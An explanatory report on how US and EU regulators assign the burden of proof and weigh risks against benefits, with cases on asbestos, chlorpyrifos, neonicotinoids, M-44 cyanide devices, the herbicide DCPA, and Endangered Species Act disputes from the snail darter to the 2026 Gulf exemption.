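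The court also criticized the EPA's comparison of costs and benefits. The agency expected the whole ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if later ones were discounted, for $450 million to $800 million. That is between $2 million and $5 million per life. But the court went through the ban product by product and found that some parts cost far more per life. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that the ban would save more lives after 2000, where its calculations stopped. This was probably true, because asbestos diseases take decades to appear, but the court refused to let benefits that the agency had chosen not to count justify almost any cost.

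The ruling on substitutes shows how the duty to produce evidence can move between the parties. The court did not expect the EPA to find and test every possible replacement for asbestos, but once the companies produced credible evidence that replacement brakes might cause road deaths and that plastic pipe carried its own cancer risk, the EPA had to answer it. That seems reasonable, since a ban does not protect people if it moves them to a worse product. The requirement to rule out each milder measure was harder to defend, because the EPA had to do another round of analysis for each one, even when the substance it wanted to ban was known to kill.

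The court left part of the ban in place, letting the EPA prohibit products that were already out of production (clarification in the Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). But Rothschild (2024) notes that after the decision the agency stopped trying to ban chemicals under TSCA, which people came to regard as a dead letter. Sachs found the term "unreasonable risk" more than 35 times in the old statute, each time with the burden on the EPA. A company had little reason to study its own chemical, since the results could only help the agency's case.

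### The chemicals law since 2016

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now has to decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or non-risk factors", according to EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must regulate the chemical until it no longer is, according to the National Law Review's *EPA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes TSCA Rulemakings* (2026). The EPA does consider costs when it chooses among measures.

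The reform also made it easier for the EPA to get evidence. Under the old law, the EPA generally needed signs of risk or heavy exposure before it could demand tests, even though the tests were supposed to reveal the risk. It can now order tests when it needs data for an evaluation. A company can't start making a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding on its risk. For chemicals already in use, though, a restriction still fails if the EPA cannot support it with substantial evidence.

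By October 2026 the reform had not produced a settled system. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) describes the third attempt since 2016 to write procedures for evaluating risk. The latest proposal would let the EPA leave particular uses and exposures out of an evaluation. That would matter a good deal to the burden of proof, because a chemical with ten minor uses may look acceptable when each use is considered separately but not when they are considered together.

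The agency has also lost in court, both over exposures it left unregulated and over restrictions it imposed. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent back the EPA's rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the agency lacked substantial evidence for leaving some exposures unregulated, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of risk behind it, citing errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence. The National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that one law firm considers the ruling the most influential under TSCA since *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. As of June, the Fifth Circuit had not yet decided a challenge to the EPA's 2024 ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported.

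Congress may change the law again. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that committees in both houses had drafted significant amendments by mid-2026 but had not introduced them. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

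### When the maker must prove safety

American drug law shifted the burden of proof to the maker in two steps. From 1938 a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling. In 1962 Congress reversed that default, so that nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it, and also required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked.

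"Substantial evidence" is a much tougher test for a drug's effectiveness than for an EPA chemicals rule. When judges review a chemicals rule, it means whatever a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. For a drug's effectiveness, it means adequate and well-controlled investigations, normally clinical trials. The standard for drug safety is more flexible, because the FDA accepts serious side effects if the benefits justify them. Approval also doesn't rule out rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, that result is still consistent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 under the three-over-n rule.

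American law gives the EPA less room to consider benefits when it regulates pesticide residues in food. The agency may weigh a pesticide's value to farmers when it licenses the product. But under a 1996 law, it may set a tolerance (the maximum residue allowed on a crop) or leave one in effect only if it finds a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure. It must also add a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would protect them.

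### Chlorpyrifos

The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how long a product can stay in use even when the law requires proof that it is safe. In 2007 two environmental groups, the Pesticide Action Network and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned the EPA to revoke every tolerance (legal limit on residue in food) for chlorpyrifos because they worried that it could damage children's developing brains. Researchers at Columbia University later linked exposure before birth to lower IQ in a group of New York children, but they would not give the EPA their raw data, citing the families' privacy, and scientists disagreed about how far to rely on the study.

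The EPA proposed in 2015 to revoke the tolerances because it could not find them safe. In 2017, under a new administration, it denied the petition, saying the science was unresolved, and in 2019 it rejected the groups' objections. In effect, it had made the petitioners prove harm. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021, in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan*, that the EPA could not do this. The agency could keep the tolerances only if it found them safe, so unresolved science was a reason to revoke them. The court gave the EPA 60 days to act on the petition, which was nearly 14 years old.

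That August the EPA revoked all the tolerances. Farm groups and a manufacturer challenged the decision in the Eighth Circuit. EPA staff had concluded in 2020 that use on 11 crops in certain regions could probably meet the safety standard if other uses ended. In *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* (2023), the court held that the EPA should have considered keeping those uses. It set aside the whole revocation, which brought the tolerances back into force. In December 2024 the EPA proposed to revoke them for everything except the 11 crops, which include sugar beet, soybeans, apples and wheat.

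The two rulings are compatible. The Ninth Circuit decided who loses if nobody can establish safety, and the Eighth Circuit decided that the EPA must consider which uses might meet the safety standard before it revokes all the tolerances. For most of the time since 2007, though, neither rule made much practical difference, because the tolerances stayed in force while the agency decided. A burden of proof puts little pressure on a maker that can keep selling until someone rules on whether the burden has been met.

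### The European Union's lower threshold for acting

Most experts think the precautionary principle does not require shifting the burden of proving safety to the maker, according to Bourguignon. The European Union's courts have left a burden on the authorities but made it lighter.

The main case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided in 2002 by what is now the EU's General Court. Pfizer made virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, withdrew the drug's authorisation. Ministers feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition did not think the evidence showed an immediate risk to public health.

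The court upheld the withdrawal. It held that the EU could act before science had fully established the reality and extent of a risk, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. The authorities had to carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as they could and point to data that adequately supported their concern. They could depart from their advisers' opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. The Council could act on a well-supported risk without having to show, as OSHA did, that a significant risk was more likely than not. Pfizer argued, in effect, that nobody had shown the transfer of resistance to be harming patients, but the court's test did not require such proof.

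The EU applied a similar approach to neonicotinoids, insecticides that spread through a plant and can reach its pollen and nectar. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority identified high acute risks to honeybees from some uses of three of them, clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam, and found gaps in the data for many other uses. In response, the European Commission prohibited their use on many crops that attract bees that May, with exceptions such as greenhouses. In 2018, after a further assessment, it extended the prohibition to all outdoor uses.

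Bayer, which made two of the three insecticides, challenged the 2013 restrictions. Pesticide makers bear the burden of proof when they apply for EU approval. In this case, however, the Commission was reopening approvals that had not yet expired, so the General Court held in May 2018 that the burden was on the Commission. The Commission could meet it by showing that new knowledge had undermined the earlier finding of safety, without proving that the insecticides were killing bee colonies. Bayer lost, and the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2021.

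BASF won most of its case about fipronil, an insecticide from a different chemical family, on the same day that Bayer lost. The Commission had restricted fipronil without assessing what the restriction would cost or what would happen if it took no action. So the Commission had to consider the consequences even under the lighter standard of proof.

### Can anyone prove safety?

Critics of putting the burden of proof on makers often say that nobody can prove a negative. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Sachs cites, objected strongly to making people and businesses prove that they will do no harm. The three-over-n rule partly supports him, because 3/*n* never reaches zero, however many people use a product without injury. If the law demanded proof of zero risk, no maker could meet the standard, and makers would have no reason to test anything.

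Sachs answers that regulators can shift the burden of proof to a product's maker without demanding zero risk. They could require the maker to show only that the risk is below some limit, or that the product's benefits exceed its risks. Existing laws mostly work this way. The FDA accepts side effects, the standard in American food law is reasonable certainty, and the court in *Pfizer* rejected zero risk as a condition for keeping a product on the market. The burden is therefore not impossible to meet in principle, but whether a maker can meet it in practice depends on the limit. Showing directly that a risk is below 1 in a million would take a trial of about 3 million people with no injuries, which no company can run before it has sold anything.

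Pesticide makers avoid this problem by feeding high doses to animals and dividing the highest dose that seems harmless, commonly by 100, to allow for differences between species and between people. They can then justify a very low limit with a few hundred animals. But the limit's safety depends on whether the animals respond as people do and whether the divisor is large enough, so a regulator still has to decide which assumptions to accept.

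A second objection is that the burden favours large firms. A $10 million testing programme is 1 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year, but half for one that sells $20 million. The small company may drop a safe product or sell it to a bigger rival. Requiring less testing for products with few users helps. The EU's REACH law similarly requires more data as the quantity of a chemical that a company makes or imports rises. This makes sense if exposure rises with quantity, but not if a small amount could do enormous harm.

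When the agency has the burden of proof, taxpayers may fund the studies, or nobody does them and the people exposed bear the risk. The maker usually knows its product best and can test it most cheaply, so there is a good case for making it pay for the tests. The case for letting it run them is weaker, because it gains from a reassuring result. A regulator could choose the laboratory and charge the maker for the work.

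## Weighing danger to the public against the people who rely on a product

When farmers, patients or airlines depend on a product that may be dangerous, legislators have to decide how far an agency may take their losses into account. American statutes contain three main instructions:

- Consider safety alone: under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits for common air pollutants that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, whatever it costs to meet them.
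- Protect people as far as feasible: under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, OSHA must set limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health to the extent that employers can feasibly manage.
- Balance risks against benefits: under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the EPA decides whether a pesticide's risks are reasonable given what people gain from using it.

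These instructions can lead to different decisions on the same facts. Suppose a weedkiller causes 10 deaths a year among farm workers. Closed spraying equipment would prevent 8 of them for $200 million a year, and a ban would prevent all 10 for $500 million. An agency that could consider only safety would probably ban the weedkiller, because two workers a year would still die with the new equipment. An agency that had to protect workers as far as feasible would order the equipment if growers could afford it, even at $25 million per death prevented. An agency that balanced risks against benefits, and valued preventing a death at $10 million, would do neither.

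### Balancing under the pesticide law

With few exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it for particular uses. The maker must show that the product will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". The U.S. Code defines these effects as any unreasonable risk to people or the environment, taking into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide. Residues in food must meet the stricter safety test that governed chlorpyrifos. For pesticides that protect public health, such as those that kill mosquitoes, the EPA must weigh the pesticide's risks against those of the diseases it helps prevent.

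On paper, the burden of proof always rests with the maker and others who want to keep the product registered, as the EPA noted in an order in the Federal Register (2024). The agency reviews each registration every 15 years, and makers must report new information about harm in the meantime. The EPA has three procedures for withdrawing a product.

| Procedure | What the EPA must find | When sales stop |
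|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | The pesticide generally causes unreasonable adverse effects in common use | After any hearing, which the EPA expects to take at least 18 months |
| Suspension | Leaving it on sale during the cancellation process would be an "imminent hazard" | After a faster hearing, which the EPA expects to take about four months |
| Emergency suspension | The danger is too urgent to wait even for the faster hearing | Immediately |

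Before proposing to cancel a pesticide, the EPA must consider how the cancellation would affect farm production and food prices, and must normally send its analysis to the Secretary of Agriculture 60 days in advance. It must also consider restricting the pesticide instead. A cancellation takes effect after 30 days unless the maker corrects the problem or someone it would harm, such as a grower, requests a hearing.

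Suspension involves the same balancing over a shorter period. If the harm and the benefits both build up evenly, shortening the period reduces them in proportion and doesn't change which is larger. The courts have therefore required harm that is more likely, more immediate and more severe than the EPA would need to show for a cancellation. They have told the agency to consider those three factors, along with the public benefits of continued use and the quality of the agency's information. The maker has five days to request a hearing, which must start within another five unless both sides agree to delay it. Once the evidence has been presented, the presiding officer has 10 days to recommend a decision, and the head of the EPA then has seven days to make it.

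The maker can still request the faster hearing after an emergency order. The order expires after 90 days unless the agency has begun the cancellation process.

The statute's definition of an imminent hazard covers wildlife as well as people. It includes any situation in which leaving a pesticide in use during cancellation proceedings would pose an "unreasonable hazard to the survival" of a species listed under the Endangered Species Act, so the EPA could suspend a pesticide that threatened no human being. But the suspension provisions let the EPA skip the consultation with the Secretary of Agriculture only when the hazard is to human health.

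### Cyanide devices for killing coyotes

An M-44 is a spring-loaded device that a trapper stakes into the ground and coats with scented bait. When an animal pulls at the bait, the device fires sodium cyanide into its mouth. Wildlife Services, the branch of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) that controls troublesome wild animals, uses M-44s mainly against coyotes and foxes that prey on livestock.

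The government first registered sodium cyanide products in 1947. In 1972 the EPA banned sodium cyanide and several other poisons for use against predators. It allowed sodium cyanide again in 1975, but only in M-44 devices and with restrictions on where and how people could set them. USDA and five states now hold the registrations, and only trained and certified applicators may use the devices.

In March 2017 a 14-year-old boy, Canyon Mansfield, touched an M-44 cyanide device near his home in Pocatello, Idaho, thinking it was a sprinkler head. The cyanide killed his dog and put him in hospital. He survived, probably because the wind carried most of the powder away. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Endangers Wild Animals by Authorising Lethal Cyanide Bombs*, Wildlife Services admitted negligence in 2020 and paid the family $38,500. Predator Defense, which campaigns against the devices, has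 counted at least 42 people who set one off by accident since 1984, and more than 50 family dogs killed since 1990. It also counts the death of a Utah man in 2018, 15 years after an M-44 poisoned him, because his death certificate listed cyanide exposure.

Wildlife Services' own figures suggest that M-44s kill few animals other than their targets. The devices killed 13,232 animals in 2017 and 6,579 in 2018, according to the Martin County Messenger's *EPA announces revised decision for coyote killing bomb*. A little over 200 of the animals killed in 2018, or about 3 per cent, were not intended targets. CounterPunch's *Republicans Want Cyanide Bombs on Public Lands* (2026), an opinion piece, attributes to the EPA a non-target share of at least 50 per cent, which is very hard to reconcile with those counts. It also quotes a campaign group's list of species killed by M-44s, including grizzly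 bears, bald eagles, Mexican wolves and California condors. Even a 3 per cent share can matter if some of the animals belong to a species with only a few hundred left. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, argues that Wildlife Services keeps poor records and that the true numbers are probably much higher.

Ranchers have a strong case for keeping the devices. In a statement that the EPA (2019) published with its decision on M-44s, the president of the American Sheep Industry Association put livestock producers' losses to predators at more than $232 million a year. According to a USDA survey for 2015, coyotes killed about 17,000 cattle and just over half of the 239,000 calves lost to predators. Most of these losses come during lambing and calving, and some ranchers lose more than others. The industry as a whole can absorb the losses, but that doesn't help a rancher who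 loses 40 of 400 lambs in one spring.

M-44s also work at night and in rough country, with nobody present. Guard dogs and fences are harder to use when a flock grazes over thousands of acres, and shooting coyotes from aircraft puts the crews at risk. Wildlife Services says in *The Use of Sodium Cyanide in Wildlife Damage Management* (2019) that it also uses sodium cyanide against animals that prey on threatened and endangered species, so a ban could harm some protected animals while sparing others. Even by Predator Defense's count, accidents involving people have averaged about one a year. Ranchers could reasonably object to giving up a tool they depend on to remove such a small risk, when warning signs and greater distances from houses might reduce it further.

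The EPA largely accepted this argument. Conservation groups had petitioned it in August 2017 to cancel the registrations, but the agency refused because it was already reviewing them, according to Beyond Pesticides' *EPA Denies Petition to Stop Cyanide Use that is Killing Wildlife*. It received about 20,000 comments during that review, the overwhelming majority against renewal. Two of the petitioning groups had organised a write-in campaign, according to WRAL's *Facing opposition, EPA backtracks on use of 'cyanide bombs'*, so the total is better evidence of strong feeling than of general public opinion. In early August 2019 the EPA renewed its approval in an interim decision. The head of the agency withdrew the decision on 15 August, saying in a statement (EPA, 2019) that the matter needed more analysis and further discussion with USDA and the states.

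In December 2019 the EPA approved M-44s again with tighter restrictions. It prohibited them within 600 feet of a home, unless the landowner was cooperating and had given written permission, and within 300 feet of public paths and roads, up from 100. Applicators also had to put up two raised warning signs near each device instead of one. The 600-foot limit would have applied to the device in Pocatello, which was about 350 feet from the Mansfields' house, according to CounterPunch. But warning signs don't protect eagles and wolves. The restrictions also took years to reach some users. The EPA approved New Mexico's new label only in March 2025, according to its *Label Amendment* (2025).

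The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages 245 million acres of federal land, went further. In 2023 it barred Wildlife Services from using M-44s there, although Wilderness Watch's *Tell BLM* dates the ban to February 2024. Its parent department had told Congress in 2022 that the devices could injure or kill people, pets and protected species. In April 2026, under a new administration, the BLM and Wildlife Services signed a memorandum that omits the ban but requires Wildlife Services to notify local BLM offices before using M-44s. The department told Public Domain (*Trump Admin Opens Door to Resumed ‘Cyanide Bomb’ Use on BLM Land*) that the memorandum did not itself authorise any use and that the BLM would consider each proposal separately.

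By then, Wildlife Services had nearly stopped using the devices. M-44s killed 202 animals in 2025, down from 4,664 in 2024, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *“Cyanide Bombs” Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026), which doesn't explain the fall. Even if all 202 were coyotes, they made up only about 0.3 per cent of the 61,266 coyotes Wildlife Services killed by all methods that year. That weakens the claim that ranchers cannot do without M-44s, but figures for livestock losses in the same year would be a better test.

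### The herbicide DCPA

In August 2024 the EPA used its emergency power for the first time in almost 40 years, to stop all use of DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal. Growers used it mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. The EPA justified the halt with a laboratory study that DCPA's only manufacturer, AMVAC, had submitted more than six years late. No case like Canyon Mansfield's had drawn attention to the chemical.

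By 1999, studies had suggested that DCPA affected the thyroid gland in rats. In 2013 the EPA ordered AMVAC to supply more than 20 studies, including one on thyroid development before and after birth, which was due in January 2016. The company submitted some inadequate studies and left out others, according to the EPA (2024). In April 2022, because of the missing data, the agency began proceedings to suspend the ingredient used to make DCPA products. The thyroid study arrived that August, and DCPA had stayed on sale throughout.

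The study found that 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight per day disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses. Ten times that dose had no harmful effect on the mothers' thyroids, so a pregnant worker might have no warning that anything was wrong. In people, low thyroid hormone before birth can impair brain development and reduce IQ. The EPA found no effect on the fetuses at 0.1 milligrams, and used that dose to calculate a margin of exposure:

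margin = 0.1 / a person's estimated daily dose

The EPA wanted the customary margin of at least 100. For workers who mixed or sprayed the one product still for sale to growers, the margin fell short in 37 of 39 situations even with the best available protection. The lowest margin was 0.065, so the worker's dose was about 15 times the dose that had been harmless in rats. Some workers' doses even exceeded the 1 milligram that had disturbed the fetuses' hormones. The EPA had not shown that DCPA had injured any particular child, but its conclusion didn't depend on requiring a margin as large as 100.

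The EPA published its assessment in May 2023 and then spent about a year discussing restrictions with AMVAC. The company offered to end use on turf, limit how much each worker handled and prohibit spraying near homes. In April 2024 it also stopped sales voluntarily. The EPA concluded that no practical combination of measures would make DCPA safe enough. Growers could still legally use their remaining stocks, and AMVAC could resume sales at any time. Cancellation was likely to take at least 18 months and an ordinary suspension about four months, so the agency decided that pregnant workers should not remain exposed while it held hearings.

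It also estimated growers' losses in what it called a "rough and ready balancing", a phrase from an earlier court case. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale might lose up to 20 per cent of their revenue. Broccoli growers who planted seed directly in the field would lose about 1 per cent if they could hire people to weed by hand, but perhaps 9 per cent if they couldn't. Growers of green onions and leeks in California had no other registered herbicide to use before the crop emerged. Prices for shoppers were unlikely to rise, because many of these crops trade on world markets. AMVAC soon gave up its registrations voluntarily, according to an EPA announcement, and the final cancellation order appeared that October.

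### How the weighing can go wrong

Much of the information about a product's benefits comes from people who want to keep it. This is partly unavoidable, because ranchers know what predators cost them. FIFRA adds to the imbalance by requiring the EPA to consult the Secretary of Agriculture about how a cancellation would affect farming. When a pesticide has a public-health use, health officials also provide information, but about its benefits. An independent scientific panel normally reviews the evidence too, which helps. Before cancelling M-44s, though, the EPA would have to consult USDA, which itself holds a registration for the devices, uses them and counts the animals they kill.

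Harms spread over many people are harder to document than growers' losses. Suppose a pesticide lowers the IQ of 10,000 children by one point each. No doctor could identify any of them as a victim, because children's IQs vary far more than that for other reasons. In the DCPA case, the EPA noted that nobody would be likely to trace a child's difficulties back to a pesticide. But a grower who loses $700 an acre can show the EPA the accounts. Without the thyroid study, the agency would have had detailed figures for growers' losses and little evidence of harm to compare them with.

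A third mistake is to credit a product with all the losses it is meant to prevent. The $232 million in the EPA's announcement is what predators cost producers in total, including losses on ranches that already use M-44s. The relevant figure is how much more ranchers would lose or spend if they had to use the best alternative:

benefit = (losses + control costs with the best alternative) − (losses + control costs with the product)

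Suppose a ranch would lose $20,000 of lambs a year with no predator control. With M-44s it would lose $8,000 of lambs and spend $1,000 on the devices, for a total cost of $9,000. With guard dogs and night pens it would lose $9,000 of lambs and spend $3,000, for a total of $12,000. The benefit of M-44s is then $3,000 a year. On a remote range where dogs and pens would achieve nothing, the best alternative might be to accept the full $20,000 loss, and the benefit of M-44s would rise to $11,000. A national ban justified by the first ranch's figures would be unfair to a ranch on the remote range, so a regulator needs to know whether alternatives exist and where they work. The EPA made this comparison crop by crop for DCPA, but its 2019 announcement on M-44s did not estimate the losses that the devices prevented.

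Even an accurate estimate of total costs may not show who bears them. The EPA could expect the DCPA order to have a negligible effect on shoppers because growers would be unable to pass on their extra costs. A kale grower who lost a fifth of the farm's revenue would be paying for a protection that benefited other people's children. That loss is a reasonable argument for helping the grower replace DCPA, though a weak one for leaving it in use.

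## When a protected species is at stake

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out is likely to jeopardise a species listed as endangered or threatened, or to destroy habitat designated as critical to it. Jeopardy means an appreciable reduction in the species' chance of survival and recovery. The duty applies to dams, drilling permits and pesticide registrations, including those for M-44s. Agencies may not consider cost when applying this test, whereas the EPA can otherwise leave a harmful pesticide on sale if growers would lose enough without it.

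### How consultation works

An agency that plans an action must determine whether the action may affect a listed species. If it may, the agency consults the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS), which handles most land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which handles most marine ones. Many consultations end informally when the service agrees in writing that the action is unlikely to do harm. Formal consultation normally takes up to 90 days, and the service then has 45 days to deliver a biological opinion. If a company is waiting for a permit, officials need its consent to extend the consultation to 150 days or more.

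For the opinion, biologists describe the species' current condition, estimate how much the action would add to the pressures on it and judge whether it would put the species in jeopardy. If they find no jeopardy but expect some animals to die, the service issues an "incidental take statement", as the law firm Nossaman explains in *ESA Regulations* (2025). "Take" is the Act's term for killing, capturing or otherwise harming protected animals. The statement permits a limited amount of take as a side effect of the project and requires steps to reduce it. If the project exceeds the limit, the agency must consult again. If the biologists find jeopardy, the service must look for "reasonable and prudent alternatives" that would serve the project's purpose without putting the species in jeopardy. If none exist, the agency must drop the project or seek an exemption.

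The service's biological opinion is technically only advice, but an agency that rejects it will probably lose in court. During consultation, neither the agency nor the applicant may make irreversible commitments that would rule out an alternative. Otherwise, a builder could finish most of a dam and then argue that too much money had been spent to change course.

Both agencies must use the "best scientific and commercial data available", where "commercial" refers to trade records such as catches. The service cannot postpone its opinion to wait for a better study, and the lack of a study doesn't by itself clear the project. This rule determines which evidence counts, but not whether the species or the project gets the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is thin.

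Consultation rarely stops a project. In *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (2015), Malcom and Li examined 88,290 consultations that FWS recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. They found no project that a jeopardy finding had stopped or extensively altered. This result probably understates the procedure's influence, since agencies can change a plan before they submit it.

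### The dam and the snail darter

The Supreme Court showed how strict section 7 was in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. It expected the reservoir to bring shoreline development, recreation, flood control and enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier discovered a three-inch fish in the river, the snail darter, which lives in clear, flowing water. The Endangered Species Act became law four months later. FWS listed the fish in 1975 and designated the stretch of river the dam would flood as its critical habitat, because nobody knew of another population.

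Hiram Hill, a law student, and others sued to stop the dam. The trial judge agreed that it would probably destroy the fish's habitat, but refused to halt a project that was about 80 per cent complete. After an appeals court overruled him, TVA took the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that the Act could not apply to a dam so far along and that Congress had approved the project by continuing to fund it after learning about the fish. By then the government had spent more than $100 million.

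TVA lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that section 7 contained no exception for projects already under way, and that Congress does not implicitly repeal a law by funding a project. Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost" and had treated the value of a species as incalculable, he wrote, though he acknowledged that halting an almost finished dam for a small fish might seem curious. He thought a court could hardly weigh that value against $100 million, and that judges had no power to try in any case. In the naval sonar case 30 years later, decided under a different statute, the Court did weigh whales against military training. Justice Powell, dissenting in the TVA case, considered the result absurd and expected Congress to change the law.

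Congress did so within five months, creating a committee that could grant exemptions and directing it to consider Tellico promptly. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the dam, mainly for economic reasons. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam was 95 per cent complete and that its total benefits still did not justify the cost of finishing it. The $100 million had already been spent, so only the remaining costs mattered. The balancing that Burger had refused to do would therefore also have stopped the dam.

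Congress then overrode the committee by exempting the dam from the Act, in a clause that the dam's supporters added to a spending bill. Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and TVA closed the gates that November.

The snail darter survived. Biologists had moved some to other rivers, and later found previously unknown populations. FWS reclassified the species as threatened in 1984 and took it off the list in 2022. In January 2025, Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues concluded from its DNA and anatomy that the snail darter was an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which also lives in Arkansas and Missouri, rather than a separate species. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who argued for the fish in 1978, objected that merging species like this makes it easier to cut back the Act.

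The best data available in 1978 were therefore wrong about where the fish lived, and perhaps about what it was. The new classification might not have changed the ruling, because the 1973 Act also let FWS protect distinct interbreeding populations, but it would have greatly weakened the argument that the dam would cause an extinction. The fish's recovery owed something to the transplants, so the halt was not simply a false alarm.

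### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Burger didn't have to decide what happens when biologists are unsure, because the courts had accepted that the dam would destroy the darter's habitat. The following year Congress amended section 7 so that an agency had to ensure its action "is not likely to" jeopardise a species, rather than that it "does not". According to a congressional report on the change, the species would still get the "benefit of the doubt". Courts and the two services repeated that phrase for decades, and in practice it meant that missing evidence counted against the project.

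The case of the North Atlantic right whale tested this idea. About 380 remain, including only 70 breeding females, according to Grist's *Trump is gutting the Endangered Species Act*. Ships hit them, and they get tangled in fishing gear, including the ropes that connect lobster traps to buoys. Biologists often cannot tell whose rope injured a whale, and many dead whales are never found. In a 2021 biological opinion, NMFS concluded that the fisheries would not jeopardise the whales, but that conclusion depended on a plan to cut deaths and serious injuries by 98 per cent over ten years. Where the data were poor, NMFS had made pessimistic assumptions because it believed the law required them.

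Lobster fishers challenged the opinion, and in June 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. NMFS*. The court held that section 7 concerns likely outcomes, not the worst case, and that the best available data are not simply the most pessimistic. It noted that the 1979 report was not law and that when Congress wants an agency to be precautionary, it says so. NMFS had to describe its uncertainty using accepted scientific methods. If it still had no clear and substantial basis for predicting an effect, it had to disregard that effect.

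An invented example shows why the fishers had a point. Suppose biologists estimate yearly deaths by multiplying the number of entanglements, the share that involve American lobster gear and the share that are fatal. Their central estimates are 20, 30 per cent and 25 per cent:

20 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 1.5 deaths a year

Now suppose they take a pessimistic value for each, one that has only a 1 in 10 chance of being too low:

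30 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 6 deaths a year

The estimate has quadrupled, although if the three quantities are independent, the chance that all of them are worse than the pessimistic values is only 1 in 1,000. Readers of the opinion would see the figure of six but could not tell how much of it came from evidence and how much from caution.

An agency would do better to estimate the deaths as accurately as possible and then decide openly how much caution to apply, but Section 7 has no obvious place for that second decision. If "likely" means more probable than not, the agency can go ahead despite a 40 per cent chance of jeopardy, as though losing a species were no worse than restricting a fishery unnecessarily. Leaving out effects that nobody can estimate well is even harsher on the species, because it treats those effects as zero, and rare species usually have the least data.

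In January 2024 a young right whale washed up dead on Martha's Vineyard, and investigators identified the rope embedded in her tail as Maine lobster gear. The finding confirmed that the danger was real, but one death cannot show whether 1.5 or 6 a year is closer to the truth. The legal dispute also remains unsettled nationally, because the Ninth Circuit's older rulings still endorse giving species the benefit of the doubt.

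### The exemption committee

The Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", has seven voting members, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee*. Six are federal officials: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president appoints the seventh to represent the affected state.

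An ordinary exemption needs five votes. The committee must find that:

- there is no reasonable and prudent alternative;
- the action's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would conserve the species, and the action is in the public interest;
- the action matters regionally or nationally;
- nobody has made the irreversible commitments that the Act forbids during consultation.

It must also require reasonable measures to limit the harm. Congress did allow balancing, then, but only by a vote of named officials after consultation had failed.

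The committee has voted only four times.

| Year | Action | Main species | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Refused | Congress overrode the refusal |
| 1979 | Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Exempted, with conditions to protect the crane's habitat | The exemption took effect |
| 1992 | 44 timber sales in Oregon | Northern spotted owl | Exempted 13 of the sales | A court questioned White House contacts with members, and the BLM withdrew its request |
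| 2026 | Oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico | Rice's whale | Exempted | The exemption remains in force |

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least every three months, but it granted no exemptions that year. Its meeting on 31 March 2026 was the first in more than 30 years, according to Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026).

For that meeting, the government used a clause that nobody had used before. If the secretary of defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it, regardless of the rest of the Act. Pete Hegseth made that finding on 13 March 2026, and 18 days later the six federal members unanimously exempted all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee*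 (2026), states that the usual application process and standards do not apply to such a finding. The members therefore didn't have to look for alternatives or compare benefits, and they said at the meeting that they had to vote yes.

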